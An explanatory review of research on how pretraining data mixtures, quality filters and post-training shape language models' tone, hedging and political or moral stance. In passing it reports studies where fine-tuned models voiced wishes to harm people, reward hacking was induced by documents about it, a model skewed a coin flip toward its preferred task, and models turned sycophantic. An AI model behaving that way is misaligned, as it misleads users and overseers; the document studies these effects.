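# Measuring how the pretraining data mixture shifts a base model's tone, hedging and moral stance

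## Base models, data mixtures and the dispositions in question

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the network learns from trillions of tokens of web pages, code, papers, books and reference works. The data mixture is the list of these sources and each one's share of the training tokens. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but has not gone through post-training, the second phase, in which developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers choose mixtures mainly for their effect on abilities such as solving maths problems and recalling facts. There is much less evidence on whether the mixture also affects a base model's tone, how often its text qualifies claims, and which acts or policies that text supports.

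### From next-token prediction to an assistant

Pretraining has a single objective. Given a text of T tokens, the model assigns each token x_t a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

This formula gives every token equal weight, whether the text is true or false, polite or rude, so a token from a forum quarrel counts as much as one from a chemistry textbook. The mixture determines which texts the sum covers. If source i supplies a share w_i of the tokens, the expected loss over the whole corpus is Σ w_i L_i, a weighted average of the losses on each source. Raising w_i gives source i more influence on the parameters. A mixture could change a model's manner only through this influence, and the formula does not determine how large the change would be.

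*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each training stage for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by midtraining on 100 billion. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines midtraining as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) decays. A last stage extended the length of text the models can handle, using 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger.

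An Olmo 3 base model has trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training starts, which complicates the word "base". In Ettinger and colleagues' table of the midtraining data, sources labelled "synthetic" add up to about 57 billion of the 100 billion tokens, and roughly 14 billion of those are instruction data or written-out reasoning.

Post-training usually has three parts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example prompts and answers. Preference optimization works on whole responses. In its direct form (DPO), the model trains on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning then rewards good outputs, such as correct solutions to maths problems. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style, which makes it an obvious alternative to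 the data mixture as an explanation of tone.

Lambert also shows how the training phases affect the response to one prompt, the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, John McCain, a deadline under a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute built on the same base model, replies "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", adds his dates in office and stops. Both outputs contain the fact, but the base model places it in the sort of web page where such a sentence might occur and writes in that page's voice.

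### Three ways to change a mixture

The most direct way to change a data mixture is to change the weights of its sources. Developers can raise a source's share (upweight it) by repeating its documents or by cutting other sources. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes software that upweights a source by reading the same files more than once.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of 100 billion training tokens, and 5 percent of them, or 5 billion, are encyclopedic text. Raising that share to 20 percent takes 20 billion tokens, so the other sources must shrink from 95 billion to 80 billion. If they shrink in proportion, each keeps 80/95 of its tokens, about 84 percent, and a forum source of 10 billion falls to 8.4 billion. Encyclopedic text has then quadrupled in absolute terms and grown by a factor of (20/80) ÷ (5/95), or 4.75, relative to any other source.

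The comparison also has two confounders, repetition and the choice of what to cut. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together contain only 4.3 billion tokens in the count by Soldaini and colleagues, so a 5 percent share takes about 1.2 passes over the same articles and a 20 percent share about 4.7. The two models therefore differ in repetition as well as in register (the kind of text, such as encyclopedia entry or forum thread). With a budget of a trillion tokens, the 20 percent share would need some 47 passes, far more than the cap of four to seven repeats per source that Ettinger and colleagues use. As for what to cut, if the developer drops all 10 billion tokens of forum text and cuts the other 5 billion from other sources, a more detached tone could be due to the missing forum arguments as easily as to the added encyclopedia text.

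Wikipedia's actual share of training data is much smaller than 20 percent. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) includes three passes over English Wikipedia, which raise its share from about 0.8 percent of the raw bytes to 1.5 percent of the mix. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports four passes over its Wikipedia data in a midtraining mix of 300 billion tokens. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 percent of the pretraining mix for Olmo 3.

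Developers now set mixing weights by experiment. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes, used a regression to predict benchmark performance from the mixing weights, and chose the weights with the best predicted result. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the same approach at a larger scale, using 152 open datasets, with documents divided into 200 buckets by topic and quality, and just over 1,000 small training runs. Neither procedure optimizes for tone, hedging or stance, so any effect on the model's voice would be a by-product. But the weights chosen for Olmo 3 sharply increased the share of science, technology and software pages in its web text, which presumably changed the average style of that text.

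The second way to change the mixture is to use a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents stay in the corpus. It can change the mixture drastically even when the list of sources stays the same. Soldaini and colleagues object to the name because such filters select text by "criteria that are inherently ideological", and "quality" wrongly suggests a judgement of how informative a page is.

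The third way is to add synthetic text, which another model has written or rewritten. This can change the voice while keeping the subject matter. Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit posts and comments from academic subforums into multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9 percent of the midtraining tokens. The questions may preserve the Reddit users' knowledge, but probably not the way the users talked to one another.

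The effect of a data source on benchmark scores can depend on how the rest of the corpus was filtered. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) replaced a third of several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv papers and code. This raised the average benchmark score from 23.7 to 25.9 on C4, an older and more loosely filtered web corpus, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 on the paper's own strictly filtered corpus. A source's effect on tone may well depend on filtering too.

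### The open corpora

Tracing a model's manner to its training data requires knowing that data, which is impossible for most models. Li and colleagues note that even Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose parameters are public, have only coarse descriptions of their training sets. The question is testable because a few groups have published whole corpora.

The Pile is the most deliberately varied of them, combining web text with patents, court opinions, philosophy papers, film subtitles and Enron emails. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, used only web pages. They avoided learned quality filters so as not to add bias, and they removed Wikipedia and arXiv because they expected users to combine the corpus with curated sources. Dolma combines several sources, and Dolma 3 is its successor for Olmo 3. DCLM, from Li and colleagues, and FineWeb-Edu, from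 Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) in *The FineWeb Datasets*, also contain only web text, but both were made with learned filters that discarded most of the original text. All six corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Corpus | Size | Sources | Filter on the web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 825 GiB before repeats | 22; filtered Common Crawl 18%, biomedical papers 14%, books from one collection 12% | Classifier that keeps pages similar to those Reddit users link to |
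| RefinedWeb | 5 trillion tokens, 600 billion of them public | Common Crawl only | Hand-written rules and a blocklist of sites |
| Dolma | 3.1 trillion tokens | Web 81%, code 13%, Reddit 3%, papers 2%, books and encyclopedias under 1% | Hand-written rules, plus classifiers that delete hateful or obscene sentences |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9 trillion tokens | Web 76%, academic PDFs 14%, code 7%, maths pages and arXiv 3%, encyclopedias 0.04% | Classifier in the style of DCLM; up to seven copies of the top-scoring pages |
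| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion tokens, from a pool of 240 trillion | Common Crawl only | Classifier; top 10% of documents |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion tokens, from 15 trillion | Common Crawl only | Educational score of at least 3 out of 5 |

Some of these choices bear directly on tone. Dolma uses sentence-level classifiers, trained on a public set of toxic comments, to remove hostile language. It also includes Reddit as a separate source, which the source list of Dolma 3 Mix does not. The later corpus therefore lacks Dolma's only dedicated source of informal argument, though its web crawl may still include forum pages.

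Measuring the effect of the data mixture requires a mixture ablation, an experiment that trains models alike except for the data mixture and compares the results. Comparing the prose of one finished model from each corpus would not show which difference mattered, because such models also differ in size, architecture and number of training tokens.

### Two filters, step by step

Li and colleagues start with web text that has already passed rule-based filters for spam and boilerplate. They train fastText, a simple, fast classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words, on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half negative. The negatives are a random sample of web pages. The positives come from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions with answers, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask for simple explanations.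 The classifier scores every page by its resemblance to the positives, and they keep the top tenth in the corpus.

The choice of positive examples matters a great deal. Li and colleagues changed only these examples, keeping the same pool and 10 percent threshold, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each resulting corpus. The model averaged 35.7 on 22 benchmark tasks when the positive examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were instructions and Reddit explanations. The gain is in question answering and reasoning, so it is not evidence about tone. But a filter that uses only words and word pairs almost certainly selects for phrasing, and here it favors the phrasing of somebody explaining something to a person who asked. Ettinger and colleagues went further in this direction for Dolma 3, adding two collections of chatbot conversations to the positive examples.

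To build FineWeb-Edu's filter, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an assistant model, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Under their prompt, a page earns its score one point at a time. The first point is for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and the third is for coherent material that introduces key concepts from a school curriculum. The fourth requires "a clear and consistent writing style", like that of a textbook chapter, and the fifth requires writing that is easy to follow. Penedo and colleagues aimed the prompt at primary and middle school level to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as arXiv abstracts.

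Scoring 15 trillion tokens in this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small regression model to predict the scores from a numerical representation of each page. They used 410,000 scores for training and the rest for testing. At a threshold of 3, the model reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 82 percent against the assistant's scores. They then ran it over all of FineWeb and kept the pages scoring 3 or above, about 9 percent of the tokens. The choice of threshold greatly changes how much text remains. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 retains 5.4 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 3 retains 1.3 trillion.

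Penedo and colleagues also report something close to a register test. They trained matching 1.7-billion-parameter models on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, then measured perplexity, which is lower the more probability a model assigns to a text. On Reddit text, perplexity rose from 23.8 for the FineWeb model to 29.9 for the FineWeb-Edu model. It nearly doubled on a set of tweets by white Americans, from 98.5 to 192.4, and more than doubled on tweets in African American English. On scientific papers it fell from 12.2 to 10.2. The FineWeb-Edu filter therefore changed which registers the model predicts well. These results don't show whether it also changed the register in which the model writes, since a model that predicts Reddit text poorly may still produce a passable forum post after a forum-like prompt. Topic and register are also confounded, because the filter raised the share of pages on education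 and history and lowered the share on business and entertainment.

In both cases text written for assistants, or scores assigned by one, shaped the corpus before post-training began.

### Tone, hedging and moral stance as things to count

A disposition here means a tendency in a model's writing that holds across many prompts, so one rude continuation is not evidence that a model is rude. Two registers might treat a cap on rents differently. An encyclopedia entry could read, "Rent caps may reduce the supply of housing, although economists disagree about the size of the effect." A forum post could read, "Rent caps wreck the housing supply, full stop, and the clowns who vote for them never learn."

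Tone is the manner of a text, such as formal, hostile, warm or detached. The encyclopedia sentence is detached and the forum sentence is hostile. To measure tone, a researcher can sample a thousand continuations from a model, have readers or a classifier label each one, and report the share with each label. Tone can vary while content hardly changes. Lambert illustrates this with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One opens with "You'll be fine" and the other with "That sounds really stressful", but both mainly advise practising and getting some rest.

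Hedging is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "perhaps" or "I think". The encyclopedia sentence has "may" and a clause about disagreement, and the forum sentence has no hedge. The natural measure is the share of factual claims that carry such a marker. Counting hedge words per thousand words is easier but less reliable, because a word like "may" can also give permission, as in "you may leave", and because a text with few claims has little to hedge. Neither measure shows whether the doubt is warranted, since a model could hedge constantly about things it predicts correctly every time.

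Moral stance is consistent approval or disapproval of acts or policies; the part that concerns policies is political stance. The forum sentence opposes rent caps, while the encyclopedia sentence reports a possible cost and takes no side. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, who found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they sampled, define a model's stance as its consistency in supporting or opposing a policy. For a set of documents they compute

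(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. Sixty in support and twenty against give +0.5; forty of each give 0. Applied to a model's continuations, the same formula yields a comparable figure. It leaves out neutral texts, so a model that takes sides in 8 continuations out of a thousand can score the same as one that takes sides in 800. A usable report would give the share of continuations that take any side as well.

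The two rent-cap sentences differ in tone, hedging and moral stance all at once. The three tend to change together in real text because each register typically combines them in a particular way, but they can also vary separately. "I think rent caps might be unfair to people still looking for a flat" is courteous and hedged, and it opposes the policy. A study that measured only one of the three could easily conclude that the mixture had changed the model's opinion when it had changed only the tone or hedging.

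The mixture's effect can be measured by comparing two models that have the same architecture, number of training tokens and training procedure, and differ only in their data mixture. Both models get the same prompts, and we count how often different tones, hedges and moral stances appear in many sampled continuations. We can then see how far apart the models are, and whether that gap is larger than the gap between two training runs on the same mixture. Dataset builders already train models that come close to this design. Penedo and colleagues trained two models for each version of their data, with different random seeds and different random samples, for more than 70 models in all. They compared the models on eight benchmarks of knowledge and common sense and then released them, so they could be used to start measuring tone, hedging and moral stance.

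## The view that the data mixture sets dispositions and post-training selects among them

Some researchers expect base models pretrained on different data mixtures to differ in tone, hedging and moral stance, and expect part of the difference to outlast post-training. In their view, a model learns many ways of writing and acting during pretraining, the mixture determines how common each one is, and post-training selects among them. A statistical argument supports the claim that the base models will differ. The claim that part of the difference persists in assistants rests on experiments, few of which vary the mixture itself.

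### The mixture as a prior over sources

Consider a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly. Its continuation of a prompt x must depend on which source x probably came from. If p_k is the distribution of text in source k, and w_k is that source's weight, the probability of a continuation y is

p(y|x) = Σ_k p(k|x) p_k(y|x), where p(k|x) ∝ w_k p_k(x).

The second part is Bayes' rule, with the mixture weights as the prior and the prompt as the evidence. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used a similar formula in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They sum over hidden "concepts" behind documents, such as the usual pattern of a Wikipedia biography. A source is a coarser version of such a concept.

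Suppose one corpus is 90 percent forum text and 10 percent encyclopedia, and another is 60 percent forum and 40 percent encyclopedia. The formula gives these shares of forum-like answers:

| Prompt | 90/10 corpus | 60/40 corpus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in both sources | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 50 times likelier in the forum | 99.8% | 98.7% | 1.1 points |
| 4 times likelier in the encyclopedia | 69% | 27% | 42 points |
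| 50 times likelier in the encyclopedia | 15% | 3% | 12 points |

A prompt such as "Rent control is" could open either kind of text, so the mixture weights largely determine what follows. They matter little when a prompt ends with "EDIT: thanks for all the replies", which clearly marks it as forum text. Mixture effects should therefore show up mainly on underspecified prompts, those that leave the source uncertain even after the weights are taken into account. In this example, the largest shift comes on a mildly encyclopedic prompt, because the evidence in the prompt roughly offsets the forum's larger weight.

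Suppose that 60 percent of forum answers and 2 percent of encyclopedic answers are hostile. On the neutral prompt, the hostile share falls from 54 to 37 percent. On the forum-like prompt, it falls by about 0.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with a thousand continuations per model. A researcher who tested only forum-like prompts would wrongly conclude that the mixture had no effect on tone. The formula also implies that the 60/40 model writes hostile answers less often, but that those answers are about as hostile as before, because the first few words of an answer are further evidence about its source and tend to keep the rest in the same register.

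Real models depart from the formula in several ways. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. In their experiments on a small synthetic dataset, larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, so pretraining loss alone does not determine behaviour. The formula also holds each p_k fixed while the mixture weights change. A real network uses the same parameters for every source, so more encyclopedia text may change how it writes forum posts, and it may imitate a source with a tiny share poorly. When a prompt opens a document, the relevant weight is a source's share of documents rather than its share of tokens. Forum posts are short, so their share of documents is much larger than their share of tokens.

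### From sources to characters

A forum is a crude unit because thousands of people with different tempers and opinions write in it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a finer unit, the persona, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Inferring the speaker helps a model predict text, just as inferring the source does.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI developer Anthropic, base an account of AI assistants on this idea. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its corpus, somewhat as a novelist works out what each character would do next. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with this character. They credit the idea to earlier writers.

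In the strictest version of the account, fine-tuning amounts to conditioning in the sense of probability theory. Each training example, a prompt x_i with an answer y_i, is evidence about who is speaking, and characters likely to give that answer gain weight. In the notation above, with k now standing for a character,

p(k | examples) ∝ w_k Π_i p_k(y_i|x_i).

This view would explain some odd results that Marks and colleagues collect. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests also produced statements about wanting to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than average to be malicious. Models fine-tuned to use archaic bird names put the number of US states at 38, and a person who uses those names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century. The broader hostility did not appear when the training prompts explicitly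 asked for insecure code. The view predicts this, because complying with such a request is weak evidence of malice.

Other evidence comes from models' internal activations. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompted 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to continue stories about a character with a given trait and about one with the opposite trait. For each checkpoint, they took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story. Adding this difference, called the persona vector, to the activations while the model generates text should strengthen the trait. They tested evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22 percent of pretraining, or some 13 billion tokens, although humour barely emerged even by the end. Vectors from base checkpoints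 also worked on the finished assistant, which suggests that post-training kept these directions rather than building new ones. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that simple classifiers could read emotion from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of instruction-tuned models.

These results support the claim that post-training selects among dispositions much better than the claim that the data mixture sets them. They show that a base model already represents rudeness and that an assistant still can, but not that a corpus with more rude text yields a ruder model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found qualitatively the same pattern in Apertus-8B, which has a different data mixture, so any large web corpus may contain enough rudeness to produce the vector.

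Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version goes too far, because post-training also changes text outside the Assistant's turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would assign either a task the model prefers or a harmful one. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model typically put the odds near even. If post-training only selected a character, it should not affect how the model predicts a coin flip in someone else's message. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may also affect what the model writes in other voices.

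### Learning a role from descriptions of it

The data mixture could also affect a model's dispositions through its statements about AI systems. In out-of-context learning, a model acts on information that appears in its training documents but not in the prompt, and that no training example demonstrates. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, was described as answering in German. The training set contained no German answers from Pangolin, and the test prompt gave its name and an English question without mentioning German.

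The largest GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on 300 identical copies of each description, performed the right task at most 6 percent of the time. It had scored 2 percent before fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, accuracy rose to 17 percent. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to connect two documents, the best model reached 9 percent.

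The success rates are low, and the experiment tested a task, answering in German, rather than a moral outlook. The contrast between copies and paraphrases still matters for mixture experiments. A developer who upweights a source by repeating the same files may get much less of this effect than one who adds new text on the same theme, even if the source shares are identical.

Some evidence concerns traits closer to moral conduct. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discuss, but do not demonstrate, Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its reward. The behaviour became more or less common depending on the documents, though the researchers call the work preliminary. Marks and colleagues also cite a pretraining experiment in which more text about badly behaved AI led to a worse-behaved assistant.

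### Alignment elasticity

If post-training only selects among dispositions, the ones it passed over should still be there, and further training might bring them back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls a tuned model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour "elasticity". The paper treats a language model as a compressor of its training data. It derives that when a small new dataset disturbs the model, the change in how well the model compresses each older dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the disturbance damages the fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times more than the fit to the pretraining corpus. The derivation assumes that every dataset has the same heavy-tailed statistical form and that the model compresses all the datasets jointly,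 whereas real post-training comes after pretraining.

Their first experiment tests whether moving back toward the base model is easier than moving away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets, saved each model at three successive points, and collected answers from every snapshot. They then trained later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones (backward) and earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones (forward). Training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on the instruction dataset Alpaca, the loss between the first and last snapshots was 0.1666 backward and 0.2346 forward. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. There is also a simpler explanation for the pattern, since a later snapshot has already passed through the earlier one's state, and that alone may make the earlier answers easy to predict.

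In the second experiment, which is closer to tone, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones, and measured the share of positive continuations. They repeated the procedure with safe and unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster during training on negative ones, then levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in checkpoints with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

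Ji and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as a sign that the model has come close to its pretraining distribution. But the second round of training directly opposed the first, so a fast fall may partly reflect how quickly a model learns from negative reviews. Drift back toward the base model during unrelated training would be better evidence that models tend to return to it. The experiment also varied the amount of pretraining but not the data mixture, so it cannot show that models pretrained on different mixtures would return to different behavior.

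### What the view predicts

These arguments lead to fairly definite predictions about a mixture ablation. The two base models should differ on underspecified prompts, in the direction of whichever source gained weight, but hardly at all on prompts that clearly belong to one source. After identical post-training, some of the difference should remain, mostly on matters the tuning examples did not cover. Further training on unrelated text should widen the difference again, as each model drifts back toward the behavior of its own base model.

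The claim about base models would fail if models trained on very different sources differed no more on underspecified prompts than two runs on the same mixture. This test is valid only if the sources differ in the trait being measured and there are enough samples to detect the predicted shift. The claim about assistants would fail if the base models differed clearly but the same post-training removed the difference everywhere, even on topics it did not cover, and further training did not bring it back.

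### Whether selection swamps the mixture

The most serious objection is that post-training selects so strongly that the starting proportions stop mattering. Moving from a 90/10 to a 60/40 mix of forum and encyclopedia text lowers the odds of forum to encyclopedia from 9 to 1.5, a factor of six. If an encyclopedic character is twice as likely as a forum one to produce each tuning example, then by the conditioning formula three examples more than offset that difference. After twenty of the many thousands of examples used in post-training, the forum character has less than 0.001 percent of the weight in either model.

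The best reply from those who hold this view is that a tuning example shifts the odds between two characters only if they would respond to it differently. Two courteous, careful characters, one in favour of rent caps and one against, would give the same answers to coding questions, so a million coding examples would leave their relative odds where the corpus put them. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues make a related argument about safety, that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining where the tuning data has gaps, although their own attempt to install values in pretraining failed to carry over when post-training used a different chat format. By this reasoning, tone should be the least durable of the three dispositions, because every tuning example displays a tone, while a stance on a policy that the tuning data doesn't cover could survive. The persona-vector results partly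 fit this. Supervised fine-tuning on polite answers weakened only the impolite vector, and the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened later, at the preference stage.

Reinforcement learning tests this view more directly. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models on maths text and several sets of worked problems, each with a recognizable answer format, then rewarded the models for correct answers. One base model wrote 62 percent of its answers in the format of one set, OpenMathInstruct1, and 28 percent in the format of another, TinyGSM. Within one pass over the reinforcement data, it switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new base model began with a similar split, but reinforcement learning moved it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, with lower accuracy.

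The mixture determined which format won, which supports the view, but it did not much change the base model's visible output. This makes it harder to forecast an assistant's manner by sampling from its base model. Critics of the view can also point out that in most runs the most accurate format won, whatever its initial share. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model preserved some answers in other formats, which suggests that how strongly post-training selects depends partly on a setting the developer chooses. These results cover only maths formats under a reward for correctness, and the mixture might have less influence if a preference stage rewarded a warm tone directly.

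Berglund and colleagues found an even sharper dependence on earlier text. They gave a model a small reward for positive film reviews and a reward ten times larger for answering in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A model fine-tuned on the descriptions of German-speaking Pangolin answered in German 88 percent of the time after 500 training steps and reached an average reward of 9.16. A control model fine-tuned without those descriptions never answered in German, and its average reward stayed at about 0.95. The two fine-tuning sets differed by less than 10 percent. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and here the earlier documents determined whether it produced any German.

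That reply becomes weaker as post-training grows, because longer training gives rare behaviours more chances to appear and the network more opportunity to learn things it did not learn in pretraining. Marks and colleagues concede that their account could become much less useful for this reason, although they had not noticed it predicting assistants' behaviour any less well during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially.

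## The view that post-training decides how a model behaves

Many researchers expect post-training, rather than the pretraining data mixture, to determine how an assistant behaves. Developers choose a pretraining mixture mainly for abilities, but they write or select post-training data to produce particular behaviour. A company that wants courteous, carefully hedged answers can train the model on such answers. On this view, base models pretrained on different mixtures might sound different, but giving them the same post-training would remove most of the difference.

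If this view is right, a single base model should turn into quite different assistants when developers post-train it on different data, and different base models should turn into similar assistants when they get the same data. Most of the evidence concerns a single base model.

### Example answers against forum posts

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Extroversion or Introversion?*, made an early comparison between training stages. They tried to give three chat models, of 6 to 13 billion parameters, chosen Myers-Briggs personality traits, such as extroversion or introversion, through continued pretraining on forum posts by people of the target type, SFT on example answers, reinforcement learning, or an instruction in the prompt. They then gave the models a 200-item questionnaire. Prompting generally changed the scores most, followed by SFT and reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining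 changed them least.

Continued pretraining did so despite using far more text. Its datasets came to 236.1 million tokens in total, against 21.0 million for SFT. The ratio rises to 81 to 1 for a model trained on a single trait, with about 23.6 million tokens of forum posts against 0.29 million tokens of example answers.

But the two kinds of text differed in content as well as quantity. One SFT example asked whether the model would prefer a wide circle of acquaintances or a few deep relationships, and the questionnaire included the statement "You enjoy having a wide social circle", so SFT came close to training on the test. The forum posts included remarks about calorie counts and 1930s musicals, which reveal little about anyone's extroversion. All three models had already gone through chat training. In addition, 236 million tokens is only about 0.004 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus,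 and when Chen and colleagues added more forum text, the scores moved slightly further. Their results show that SFT is a much more efficient way to install a trait, but they don't show that a whole pretraining mixture has little effect on one.

### One base model, two sets of answers

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested moral and political stance more directly in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families separately on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks with answers. During training, they repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

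Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The WildChat shift was nearly complete after 9 percent of the training steps, and Bhatia and colleagues think it probably reflects GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral answers. The smaller Qwen model also became more neutral with WildChat and more supportive with Alpaca. This fits the prediction that the same data make different base models alike, although it is unclear how much the two models' pretraining mixtures differed.

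Preference optimization after SFT usually changed stances less than SFT did. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets take nearly the same positions, so a model learns little about stance from comparing them. When they built pairs that clearly disagreed, preference optimization did change the model's stance. The changes were not always small even with standard data. One algorithm, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27. Ceron and colleagues found that post-training data can also have a political lean. A developer may therefore change a model's stance without meaning to.

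### Olmo 3's values at each stage

The Allen Institute published Olmo 3 at every stage of training, so researchers can follow one model throughout. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), Sun, Conmy and Engels measured the values of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model at five points: as a base model, then after SFT on written-out reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning. A value here is a general consideration that influences an answer, such as playfulness or respect for intellectual property.

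Their test has 43,960 queries, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. For every query, Claude 4 Opus had written 14 sample answers, ranging from strongly against to strongly in favour of each value. Another model used these samples to judge how far Olmo's answer favoured either value, and the more favoured value won the query. A Bradley-Terry model then turned the wins into a ranking. It gives each value i a score s_i such that

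P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

A value that scores 1 point higher than another should win about 73 percent of the queries between them. The scores are relative, so a value can rise in the ranking even if the model expresses it no more strongly than before. Such rankings describe some models much better than others. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026), they correctly predicted 62.4 percent of held-out comparisons for OpenAI's o4-mini and 88.1 percent for Grok-4, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

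Safety-related values such as "trauma responsiveness" rose during instruction SFT, which included data designed to teach safe behaviour. They fell again during DPO, while values such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" rose. SFT on reasoning changed the ranking of values less, and reinforcement learning changed it least. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, the longer account of the study, suggests that reinforcement learning had the least effect because Olmo's reinforcement learning rewards only answers that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions.

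However, much of the movement among the 265 values comes from how often a model refuses. For some values, the sample answers that favour the value most are consistently refusals. If a user asks for copyrighted text, for example, the answer that most favours intellectual property rights is to decline. A model that refuses more often therefore rises on many safety-related values, whatever its position on each one. Sun and colleagues gave every value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable sample answers that refuse. These scores correlated strongly with the value rankings of many commercial models, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

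Sun and colleagues then built a second test from queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not refuse, with no refusals among the sample answers. Changes in values still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. They could predict the changes during DPO fairly well from the dataset alone (a rank correlation of 0.741), but concluded that they had mostly predicted a lower tendency to refuse.

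This makes the study weaker evidence about tone and hedging than the number of values suggests. Refusal is mostly an assistant's behaviour, and a base model tends to continue a harmful request much as it continues any other text, so post-training was almost certain to change refusal more than pretraining did. But tone and hedging are already present in a base model's writing.

The effect of a dataset also depended on the model's starting point. One preference dataset, HH-Harmless, marks the safer of two answers as better, yet training on it made Olmo less safe. The preferred answers were still much less safe than those Olmo would have written by itself.

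### How much a model gives way, and on what

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user without new evidence. Many base models already show this behaviour. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and compared the base model with the released one in 29 of them. A lineage is the series of models that leads from pretraining to one released model.

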